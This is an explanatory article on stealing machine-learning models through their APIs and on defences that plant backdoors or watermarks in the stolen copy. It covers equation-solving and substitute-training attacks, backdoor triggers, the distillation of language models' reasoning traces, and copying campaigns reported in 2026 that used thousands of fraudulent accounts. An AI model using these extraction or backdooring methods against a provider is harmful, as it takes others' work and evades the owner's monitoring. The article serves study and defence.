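# Model extraction attacks on machine-learning APIs and defences that plant backdoors in the stolen copy

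## What a prediction API reveals and what counts as stealing a model

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The copier saves the outputs and trains a second model on them, which then does much the same job as the original. This is possible because companies keep trained models on their own servers and sell access to them through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends an input and receives a prediction, and the customer typically pays per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft Azure among the providers.

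Researchers call the original the victim model and the copy the substitute model. Some defences try to prevent copying. Others allow it, but the owner alters the victim, or only its answers, so that the substitute learns hidden behaviour. The owner can later use that behaviour to recognise the substitute or to break it.

### One image through a classification API

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, worked with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel with three colour values, so one input consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a victim model takes such a photograph and sorts it into one of three classes: car, truck or frog. The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit z. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

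p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a photograph of a car gets logits of 4 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for frog (the numbers in this example are invented), the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model predicts "car" because it has the highest probability.

Prediction APIs differ in how much of the model's output they return. Some return a soft label, which gives the probability of every class, while others return a hard label, which gives only the top class. In between, an API may return the top class with its score, or the scores of the few most likely classes. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and found that all four returned high-precision probabilities along with the class.

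A copier gains a good deal from those extra numbers. Add a second photograph, this time of a pick-up:

| Photograph | car | truck | frog | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saloon | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | car |
| Pick-up | 0.535 | 0.438 | 0.027 | car |

The hard labels are identical, so a copier who has only those will train the substitute towards complete certainty about "car" in both cases. The soft labels place the pick-up close to the victim's border between cars and trucks, and they give the saloon about seven times as much probability of being a truck as of being a frog. Training uses this information through the cross-entropy loss, −Σ p_i log q_i, where q holds the substitute's probabilities. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so the substitute has to learn the whole vector.

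Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed this way of training in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They called it distillation and used it to transfer what a large model (the teacher) has learned to a smaller one (the student) that takes less computation to run. Their example was a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck and will even more rarely mistake for a carrot. In their speech-recognition experiment, a model with 85 million parameters classified 44.5% of test frames correctly when trained with hard labels on 3% of the data. Training on the same 3% with soft labels from a model that had seen all the data raised this to 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for training on the full set.

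In another experiment, they removed every picture of the digit 3 from a student's training data and kept the teacher's soft labels for the other digits. After they corrected one number in the student, its bias against the class "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave that pictures of 2s, 8s and other digits were 3s. Answers about one kind of input can therefore teach a student how to behave on another kind, and a defence that hides a backdoor in the answers depends on this.

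Hinton and colleagues also divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At T = 2 the saloon's probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the small entries have more influence on training. An API customer cannot set the victim's temperature but can get the same effect by raising each returned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Jagielski and colleagues used T = 1.5 when they copied an image classifier.

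Companies commonly and lawfully use distillation on their own models. Model extraction applies the same procedure to somebody else's model without permission. The copier has black-box access, which means they can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights, architecture or training data. They send queries, pair each with the victim model's answer, and train a substitute model on these pairs, which are called the transfer set. The number of queries the copier can make is the query budget. It can be small. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) estimated in *Knockoff Nets* that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API could be made for about $30. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this procedure as standard.

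For a language model, the query is a prompt and the answer is text, which may include a reasoning trace (the intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer). Writers on language models usually call the copy the "student", as in distillation.

### Accuracy, fidelity and parameters

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, which Jagielski and colleagues classify by what the attacker wants to match. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses the same classification.

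The least demanding goal is task accuracy. The attacker wants a substitute that gives the correct answer as often as the victim does, and it need not reproduce the victim's mistakes. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the substitute gives the same answer as the victim, whether or not that answer is correct. If the pick-up in the table is really a truck, a faithful substitute will also misclassify it as a car. The two goals conflict whenever the victim is imperfect. If the victim is right on 90 photographs out of 100, a substitute that is right on all of them has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants to run a rival service or stop paying for queries, while fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to develop attacks on the copy and then use them against the victim.

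The most demanding goal is to recover the victim's exact parameters, which is impossible from answers alone because many sets of weights produce identical outputs. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. The realistic goal is therefore functional equivalence, meaning a substitute whose output equals the victim's on every possible input. Attackers have achieved this for simple models, but Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks require a number of queries that grows exponentially with their width.

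Whether a stolen copy can be expected to inherit a planted behaviour depends on what kind of copy the thief makes. A functionally equivalent copy matches the victim on every possible input, including those that trigger the planted behaviour, so it has that behaviour too. A copy made for accuracy may not. Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely ordinary training can copy a model under favourable conditions, with the attacker holding the victim's own training images and knowing the exact training set-up. On a data set of clothing pictures, fidelity reached only about 93% on normal test images. It fell to 67% on images manipulated to cause errors, and to 60% on random noise. Copies match their victims best on inputs like those they trained on, and the inputs that trigger a planted behaviour are usually different.

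### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular pattern appears in its input. In the earlier example of a classifier for cars, trucks and frogs, someone with access to the training data could copy a tenth of the photographs, paste a small white square into the bottom right corner of each copy, label the copies "truck", and add them to the data. The network learns whatever helps it predict the labels, and since every image with the square is labelled "truck", it learns to predict "truck" from the square. The finished model classifies clean photographs as well as one trained without the copies, but it classifies a photograph of a frog with the square as a truck.

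The white square is the trigger and "truck" is the target class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If the model labels 920 out of 1,000 photographs with the square as "truck", the rate is 92%.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the technique on American traffic signs in *BadNets*. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel was enough to trigger the backdoor. Backdoors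 are hard to find because they reduce clean accuracy so little that a buyer who tests the model on ordinary images will see nothing wrong.

Models that nobody has tampered with also have weaknesses. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change, often a faint pattern over the whole image, that makes a model assign most inputs to a chosen class. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, compare it to a "ghost" backdoor that exists although nobody planted it. An attacker can choose any trigger for a backdoor but has to compute a perturbation from the model's existing weaknesses, and the perturbation usually succeeds less often.

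### The owner as the attacker

In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the party who trains the model uses a backdoor to attack the customer who accepts the model. In model extraction, the thief does the training, but on labels that the owner supplies. The owner can therefore plant a backdoor in the thief's copy, either through those labels or by putting the backdoor in the original model and waiting for the thief to copy it. Gao and colleagues devote a chapter to such protective uses, which they call the "flip side" of backdoor attacks.

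An API owner has much less control than an ordinary backdoor attacker. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to edit training images, labels, training settings and even the finished weights. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, describes the owner's limits. The owner can change the answers but not the queries, so it cannot add a trigger such as a white square to the thief's training images. It also cannot tell the thief's queries from anyone else's. It may have built the service on a model from elsewhere, without the original training data or the means to retrain it. Nor can it see the thief's architecture, training method or finished copy. Orekondy and colleagues found that copying works across architectures, so the owner cannot infer the copy's design from that of the victim model.

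The assumption that the owner cannot tell thieves from customers restricts the defence most. Every customer gets the altered answers, so the changes must be mild enough that honest users still receive the right class. The assumption is pessimistic, and defences that monitor queries do not make it, but it seems right for testing a planted backdoor, because one that works when the thief is anonymous will also work when the owner has a suspect. The assumption that the owner cannot retrain the victim model is less general, since many watermarking schemes require the owner to control training.

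A defender who has no access to the stolen copy may simulate the theft by querying the protected model, training a shadow model on the answers, and checking whether the shadow model has learned the backdoor. This test relies on a guess about how the thief trains the copy. A thief who uses a different network, different images or extra data of their own may end up with a copy that behaves differently from the shadow model.

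A model watermark is a planted behaviour that lets the owner recognise the model or a copy of it. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it triggered inputs and counts how often the planted response comes back. This test, called ownership verification, requires only access to the suspect's API. A modest success rate can be enough if independent models respond that way much less often.

A backdoor meant to make the stolen copy fail has to meet harder conditions. It must work nearly every time, and somebody has to get its trigger into the inputs that the copy receives from its own users. The owner can instead make the copy worse on all inputs, without a trigger. For language models, this is called anti-distillation, and the owner does it by altering the model's outputs so that a student model trained on them learns less.

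### How the two lines of work met

Research on extraction from commercial services grew quickly after Tramèr and colleagues' work in 2016. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, attacked them through the public interfaces, and used between 650 and 4,013 queries to obtain copies that matched on every input they tested. They also tested a defence that returned only hard labels, but the attacks still worked, with up to 100 times more queries. The following year, Gu and colleagues published their backdoors as a warning about outsourced training, not as a way to protect models. In 2019 Orekondy and colleagues extended extraction to complex image classifiers, and Jagielski and colleagues copied from one trained on a billion images.

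The review by Gao and colleagues had by 2020 already included sections on backdoors as watermarks and on backdoors against model extraction. Wang and colleagues present their 2025 system as the first defence to mount a backdoor attack on the substitute model. That claim holds only if we exclude earlier schemes that trained a watermark into the victim model and relied on the thief to copy it.

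## Extracting a classifier through queries

A thief can copy a simple classifier exactly by treating its answers as equations and solving them for the parameters. This doesn't work on large neural networks, so the thief instead trains a substitute on the network's answers, which produces an approximate copy.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier on sale, and every service that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 supported it. It takes an input x made up of d numbers and chooses between two classes. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and converts the total into the probability p of one of the classes:

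p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Solving this for the total gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The customer knows x and p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them if the equations are linearly independent.

Take a model with two inputs, weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5. The thief sends three queries:

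| Query | Answer p | log(p / (1 − p)) | What it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + b |

Subtracting the top row from the other two gives w₁ = 2.000 and w₂ = −0.996, with b = 0.498. The small errors come from rounding the answers to three decimals. Amazon's service returned 16 significant digits, which makes such errors negligible. With hard labels, the thief would have learned only "yes, yes, no", which infinitely many other weights also produce.

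Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to extract a two-class logistic regression. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each extraction would cost less than ten cents. The size of the training set does not affect the cost, because a model with d input features has only d + 1 unknowns, however many records it was trained on.

With more than two classes, or with a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear. The thief can still solve them numerically by adjusting the copy's parameters until its probabilities match the victim's. Tramèr and colleagues used 530 queries to copy a five-class model with 530 parameters, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. A neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters was harder to copy, since the fitting procedure can get stuck at a solution that is only nearly right.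 With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, the copy agreed with the victim on 99.96% of the test set.

Amazon's service complicated extraction by sorting each numeric input into a range (an age into an age band, for example) before the model used it, without telling customers where the ranges began and ended. Tramèr and colleagues found the boundaries by moving one input up and down and noting where the answer jumped. Including this search, they needed 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and $0.15 to copy an Amazon model that predicts income from census data.

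Decision trees need a different method because they have no smooth formula to invert. A tree applies a series of tests to the input ("is size above 40?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class and a confidence score. The thief uses the returned class and score to tell the leaves apart. Starting from one input, the thief changes one feature at a time and uses a binary search to find the values at which the leaf changes, which reveal the tree's tests. The search can miss a test that separates two leaves with the same output. In three of the eight public trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, every leaf had a different output, but in one built from a survey about steak, 193 leaves shared 28 outputs. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank, and returned the output at the node where the tree needed the missing value. This let Tramèr and colleagues uncover the tree from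 the top down. For a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves, using blank features reduced the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150.

*Hype or Reality?*, a post on BigML's blog by atakancetinsoy (2016), called many of the results obvious, since any model that answers queries will label data, and labelled data is what one needs to train another model. The post added that no BigML customer was charging for predictions at the time, that exact recovery would not work on more complex models such as random forests, and that the company could easily detect and slow down a systematic search. The point about complex models was fair, as Orekondy and colleagues later tried the equation-solving approach on deep image classifiers and their copies did no better than chance. But the remark about labelled data weakens the post's case, because training a copy on a model's answers does work on complex models.

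### Training a substitute

Suppose the victim is a classifier for 200 species of bird. Learning-based extraction then runs as follows:

1. The thief gathers a pool of images and picks some of them as queries.
2. The thief sends these to the API and adds the answers to the transfer set.
3. The thief takes a network, usually one that somebody has already trained on public photographs, and trains it on the transfer set until its probabilities match the victim's.
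4. The thief uses the answers, or the half-trained substitute, to pick the next batch of queries, and continues until the query budget runs out.

The attacks differ mostly in how they choose queries. The simplest version of Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy and colleagues, picks public photographs at random. The researchers tested it on four victims, each a 34-layer network, using photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The table gives the copy's accuracy on the victim's test images after 60,000 queries. In the "adaptive" column, the attack learned which kinds of photograph to send.

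| Victim's task | Victim | Substitute, random | Substitute, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

Only about 1% of the 200 bird species have their own category in ImageNet, so the thief mostly sent pictures of other things and received answers that made little sense as labels. Surprisingly, the substitute still reached 89% of the victim's accuracy on real birds. As with the missing 3s in Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the small probabilities in the victim's answers made up for much of what the pictures lacked.

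The adaptive version keeps a score for each category of photograph and raises it whenever that category earns an above-average reward. One reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. In the earlier example, the saloon would earn 0.867 − 0.117 = 0.750 and the pick-up only 0.097, so the attack would send more pictures like the saloon. A confident answer suggests that the picture resembles the victim's training data, so favouring such pictures helps a great deal if the pool contains that data. When Orekondy and colleagues mixed the victim's own training images into a pool of 2.2 million, the adaptive attack on the bird classifier needed 10,000 queries to match random choice with 60,000. With unrelated photographs the gains were small, and on eye disease the adaptive attack did worse than random choice, because that victim gave confident answers to everything.

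Knockoff Nets assumes less about the victim than earlier attacks did, but it relies on public resources. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the attack, lists its requirements as a complete probability vector for every query, ImageNet photographs to send, and a complex pre-trained network to build the copy on. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the re-test found the attack works across different architectures as long as both victim and copy start from pre-trained networks. Part of the copy's ability may therefore come from the general knowledge of images in a freely available network rather than from the victim.

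### Letting the substitute choose

ActiveThief applies active learning, a family of methods for deciding which examples are worth labelling. The thief trains a first substitute on a small batch, runs it over the rest of the pool, and sends the victim the images whose labels are expected to improve the substitute most. A common choice is the images on which the substitute is least certain. If its top two class probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49 for one image and 0.98 and 0.01 for another, the thief pays for the victim's answer on the first image.

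This seems to contradict Knockoff Nets, where Orekondy and colleagues found that seeking out uncertain answers did worse than seeking out confident ones, but they measured the victim's uncertainty rather than the substitute's. A victim is often uncertain about a picture because the picture is unrelated to its task, whereas a substitute may be uncertain because it needs more training.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, extracted image and text classifiers by querying as little as 10 to 30% of a public data set. Their pool needed no labels, while the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets relies on ImageNet's categories. An earlier account of the framework, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), describes an attack that makes 30,000 queries and uses only the victim's top prediction. It reports results 4.70 times as good on images and 2.11 times as good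 on text as a baseline that queries with random noise. These ratios make the attack look somewhat better than it is, because noise is a very poor choice of query for an image classifier, and they don't show how close the copies came to their victims.

### Making up the queries

A thief who has no suitable images can use a second network, called a generator, to make them from random numbers. In this method, known as data-free extraction, the thief sends the generated images to the victim and trains the substitute on the answers. According to *D-ADD* (2025), attackers train the generator to produce either images that the victim labels with high confidence or images on which the victim and substitute disagree. When the goal is disagreement, the generator and substitute compete. The generator produces images that the substitute gets wrong, the substitute corrects those mistakes, and the generator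 has to find new ones.

The contest uses up queries quickly. To improve the generator, the thief needs to know how the victim's answer would change if each image changed slightly. An API does not reveal this, but the thief can estimate it by sending several altered versions of the same image and paying for each one. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says that two attacks of this kind, MAZE and DFME (data-free model extraction), require millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets requires thousands. Wang and colleagues considered millions of queries impractical and designed their defence only against attacks that select existing images.

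*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) replaces the competing generator used in earlier attacks with a diffusion model, which makes realistic pictures by removing noise step by step. With 5,000 queries and only hard labels in return, the substitute scored 81.58% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 12.57% for DisGuide, an earlier data-free attack, on the same budget.

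The comparison is uneven, since random guessing gets 10% on ten classes and attacks like DisGuide normally use far more queries, but the 81.58% is impressive by itself. A diffusion model trained on large collections of photographs can already draw an aeroplane or a frog, so the thief doesn't need to use queries to teach a generator to do so. Such a model probably helps much less with subjects that are rare in public photographs, such as medical scans.

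### When the API returns only the top class

An owner's most obvious countermeasure is to return hard labels, which give only the predicted class. This removes the confidence scores that the equation-solving attack uses, so the attacker has to look for inputs near the border between two classes instead. Tramèr and colleagues did so by repeatedly training a substitute model and querying the points it was least certain about. For two-class logistic regressions, an average of 827 queries produced copies that agreed with the victim on over 99% of inputs. Small neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries for 99.16% agreement on test data. They doubted that extraction requiring that many queries would save money compared with paying for predictions.

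Returning only hard labels also weakens Knockoff Nets but does not stop it. On the 256-object task, substitutes trained on hard labels reached between 76% and 84% of the accuracy that full probabilities gave. Returning the top two probabilities raised this to 91%, and returning the top five raised it to 96%.

Later attacks work directly with hard labels. One from 2022, Black-Box Dissector, erases part of an image and queries the victim model again. If the answer changes from "truck" to "car" when the loading bed is missing, the thief learns more than a single label could convey. Wang and colleagues point out that hard-label attacks get around defences that distort the probabilities without changing the top class. Such attacks also avoid a backdoor that an owner hides in the small probabilities, since a thief who keeps only the top class discards them.

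### Recovering the weights of a neural network

A later attack extends equation-solving to networks of ReLU units. The network's output has a kink where a unit's total input turns positive and the unit switches on, and an attacker can work out the unit's weights from that kink.

Consider a network with a single unit that has the weights and bias of the earlier example:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

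The thief sets x₂ to 0 and slowly raises x₁ from −1. The output stays at zero until x₁ = −0.25, then rises by 6 per unit of x₁. Just past this kink, raising x₂ lowers the output by 3 per unit. The slopes 6 and −3 give the weights as 2 and −1, up to a rescaling that leaves every prediction unchanged. With these weights, 2 · (−0.25) + b = 0 at the kink, so the bias b is 0.5.

With many units the slopes add up, and the thief can see only how much the slope changes at each kink, so two different units can look the same. A unit with weights (−2, 1) and bias −0.5 is on where the original is off, but it changes the slope by the same amount at the same place. Cryptographers who work on these attacks call choosing between the two "sign recovery". The thief must do this for every unit in a layer before attacking the next layer, whose inputs the thief controls only through the layers before it. Errors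 in one layer spread to all the layers after it.

In principle, then, a thief can recover a ReLU network almost exactly, except in some cases, such as certain two-layer networks for which Jagielski and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed grows very rapidly. In practice, finding thousands of kinks takes a great many queries and very precise answers. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) notes that attacks presented at cryptography conferences in 2020 and 2024 assumed access to exact logits, which few services would provide.

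Cryptographers have since turned to hard labels. The thief then cannot observe slopes and has to trace the border between two classes, which bends wherever a unit switches on or off. A paper at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025 showed that this can work in polynomial time, meaning the effort grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* found that some units are on for practically every input, so the border almost never bends because of them, and a single such unit can block the attack. Ignoring the unit leaves an error, and waiting for an input that switches it off gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes recovering such units from their effects on deeper layers.

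The most advanced result so far is from September 2026. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found a way to do sign recovery with fewer queries. This step had previously required large numbers of them. They carried out the whole attack using only hard labels, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. The recovered networks gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of inputs.

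Those networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. If all 784 pixels of a digit feed into the first layer, they have about 14,000 parameters. The 34-layer networks that Orekondy and colleagues copied have around 21 million parameters and a more complicated structure. For some time yet, anyone who wants to steal a commercial image classifier will have to train a substitute.

### Part of a language model

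Large language models are much larger still, but part of them can be recovered with algebra. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) mentions a 2024 attack that used carefully designed queries to recover some of the weights of production language models.

The last layer of a language model is the natural target. It takes a list of n numbers, h, that summarises the text so far and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one logit for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 entries and n is 1,000 (both figures are invented). Every answer is then a list of 50,000 logits computed from an h of only 1,000 numbers. A thief who collects the full lists for a few thousand prompts can build all the others by scaling and adding about 1,000 of the lists. The thief thus learns n, the model's internal width, and can also recover W from the same lists, up to a change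 of coordinates that nobody can determine from outside.

The attack depends on what the API discloses. Full lists of probabilities are much harder to assemble when the service returns only text or a handful of probabilities. A stolen last layer also cannot generate text without the layers beneath it, so someone who wants a working copy of a language model has to train a student model on text the original generates.

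### What holds a thief back

Money rarely limits attacks that select their queries well. Orekondy and colleagues gave the going rate for image recognition in 2019 as $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the 5,000 queries of the diffusion attack cost $5 to $10, and the 60,000 of Knockoff Nets cost $60 to $120. A data-free attack that sends two million queries costs $2,000 to $4,000. It also takes more than two days if the queries are sent one after another and each answer takes a tenth of a second, as Amazon's did in 2016. An owner who monitors queries can also notice traffic on that scale more easily.

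Finding suitable inputs is harder. In a test from *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the victim classified images of human tissue, while the thief sent everyday photographs and images from a different medical data set. The substitute's accuracy was between 36% and 40%, with little difference between soft and hard labels from the API. It worked to some extent but was too inaccurate to sell. The Knockoff Nets experiments showed a similar pattern, in that the eye-disease model had the least in common with ImageNet of all the victims and its copy lost the largest share of its accuracy.

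Many experiments give the thief unusually good data, which hides this problem. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* splits each data set into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the thief's queries and 20% for testing, so the thief's inputs come from the same source as the victim's training data. A competitor in the same business might have data like that, but success rates from such experiments will be too high for a thief who has only unrelated data.

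The complexity of the task also matters, partly through the thief's choice of network. Orekondy and colleagues copied the same victims into seven architectures. AlexNet, an old and fairly simple design, did worst, and the largest networks did best, even when they were bigger than the victim. A thief who trains a small copy to reduce computation will therefore usually get a less accurate one.

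## Copying language models from their answers

Someone who copies a language model gets far more training data from each query than someone who copies a classifier. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each using probabilities it computes for every token in its vocabulary. An answer of 500 tokens therefore gives the copier 500 hard labels, each paired with the text before it.

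Copiers usually train on such answers by supervised fine-tuning. They take a language model that somebody has already trained on a large body of text, which becomes the student, and adjust it until it gives high probabilities to the teacher's tokens. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t of the teacher's answer, and q is the student's probability for that token. Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is a prime number and the teacher answers "No". If the student gave "No" a probability of 0.3, the token adds 1.20 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

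This is the cross-entropy loss used for classifiers, with a hard label at every position. A copier who wants something closer to soft labels can send the same prompt many times. If the teacher starts 70 answers out of 100 with "No" and 30 with "Let", the student learns to divide its probability in roughly that proportion. But this takes 100 queries to estimate probabilities that an API could return in one, so a new prompt is usually a better use of a query.

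### Choosing a skill

Copiers can't query a language model about everything it knows, so they pick a skill. In the usual procedure, which Google described in February 2026, the copier sends problems from one domain and fine-tunes a student model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt, similar to ones the company had received, that asks its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with reasoning. Any customer could send such a prompt once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

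Anthropic says the copiers were most interested in coding, tool use and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task by running commands and reading the results. A record of such a session includes the files the model opened and what it did after a test failed. A student model can learn from these steps, which the finished program doesn't contain.

In mathematics and programming, the copier can also check answers before training on them by comparing them with known solutions or running the code. A teacher that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. By keeping only correct answers, the copier gets a transfer set that is more accurate than the teacher.

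Copiers make it harder for an owner to plant a mark in the copy when they ask about only one subject or test the answers before training on them. A mark hidden in a model's poems won't reach a copier who asks only about code, and if the owner's changes break the code, the copier will discard the answers that fail the tests.

### The teacher as judge

After fine-tuning, the copier can continue with reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the difference. If four answers score 9, 6, 5 and 4, the average is 6, so the differences are +3, 0, −1 and −2.

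Fine-tuning trains the student only on text the teacher wrote. When the student generates text by itself, it has to continue from its own words, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. Reinforcement learning corrects this weakness by training the student on its own attempts. A program can score a sum or a piece of code, but scoring a legal memo takes some understanding of law, so a strong language model can do it instead. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose. It also says that copiers collect tasks from Claude, since reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of different ones.

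The copying method affects what an owner can plant in the copy. Fine-tuning trains the student on the teacher's exact words, including anything the owner has hidden in them. When the teacher only scores the student's answers, the student receives one number per answer and none of the teacher's wording. The owner could still distort the scores to plant a mark, but scores can carry much less hidden information than text.

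### Why copiers want the reasoning

In the earlier question about 91, a student that sees only "No" might learn that odd numbers ending in 1 aren't prime, which is wrong for 61 and 71. A reasoning trace would show the teacher trying 2, 3 and 5 without success and then finding that 7 × 13 = 91. Each step is easy to predict from the text before it, and together the steps form a method that also works for 119 (7 × 17). The student can then write out similar steps when answering its own users, which gives it more computation to spend on each problem.

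OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, similarly explains that reasoning can reveal information the final answer leaves out and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. For this reason, several providers now hide the full reasoning trace from customers.

*Orca*, a 2023 paper by Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft, was an early sign of the value of explanations. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on step-by-step explanations from OpenAI's models. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Orca also had millions of training examples, compared with about 70,000 for Vicuna, so the explanations can't account for the whole difference.

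### The campaigns reported in 2026

The published figures on large-scale copying come from the companies that say they were copied and from the US government. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes Anthropic's figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

In February 2026, Google reported that one campaign had sent over 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models to copy their reasoning abilities. According to Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026), Google declined to name suspects but said that most such attempts seemed to come from private companies and researchers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. According to Computer Weekly,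 OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. It accused Alibaba in June and published a longer list of accusations on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the June figure comes from SCSP.

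| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
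| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic linked the 28.8 million exchanges to almost 25,000 accounts but the 151 million to just over 3,500, or about 43,000 exchanges per account. This difference is hard to explain, but Anthropic may have counted different traffic the second time.

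The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many answers a company used for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Forwarding would give a copier queries that match what the copy's future users will ask, which thieves of image classifiers often lack. Anthropic is more specific about training in Alibaba's case, and says that Claude's reasoning went into the fine-tuning of three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

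According to Search Engine Journal, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in September that the largest campaigns now exceeded 100 million prompts, a thousand times the number Google had given in February.

OpenAI's report of 30 September described a much smaller operation. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the activity. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the users were connected.

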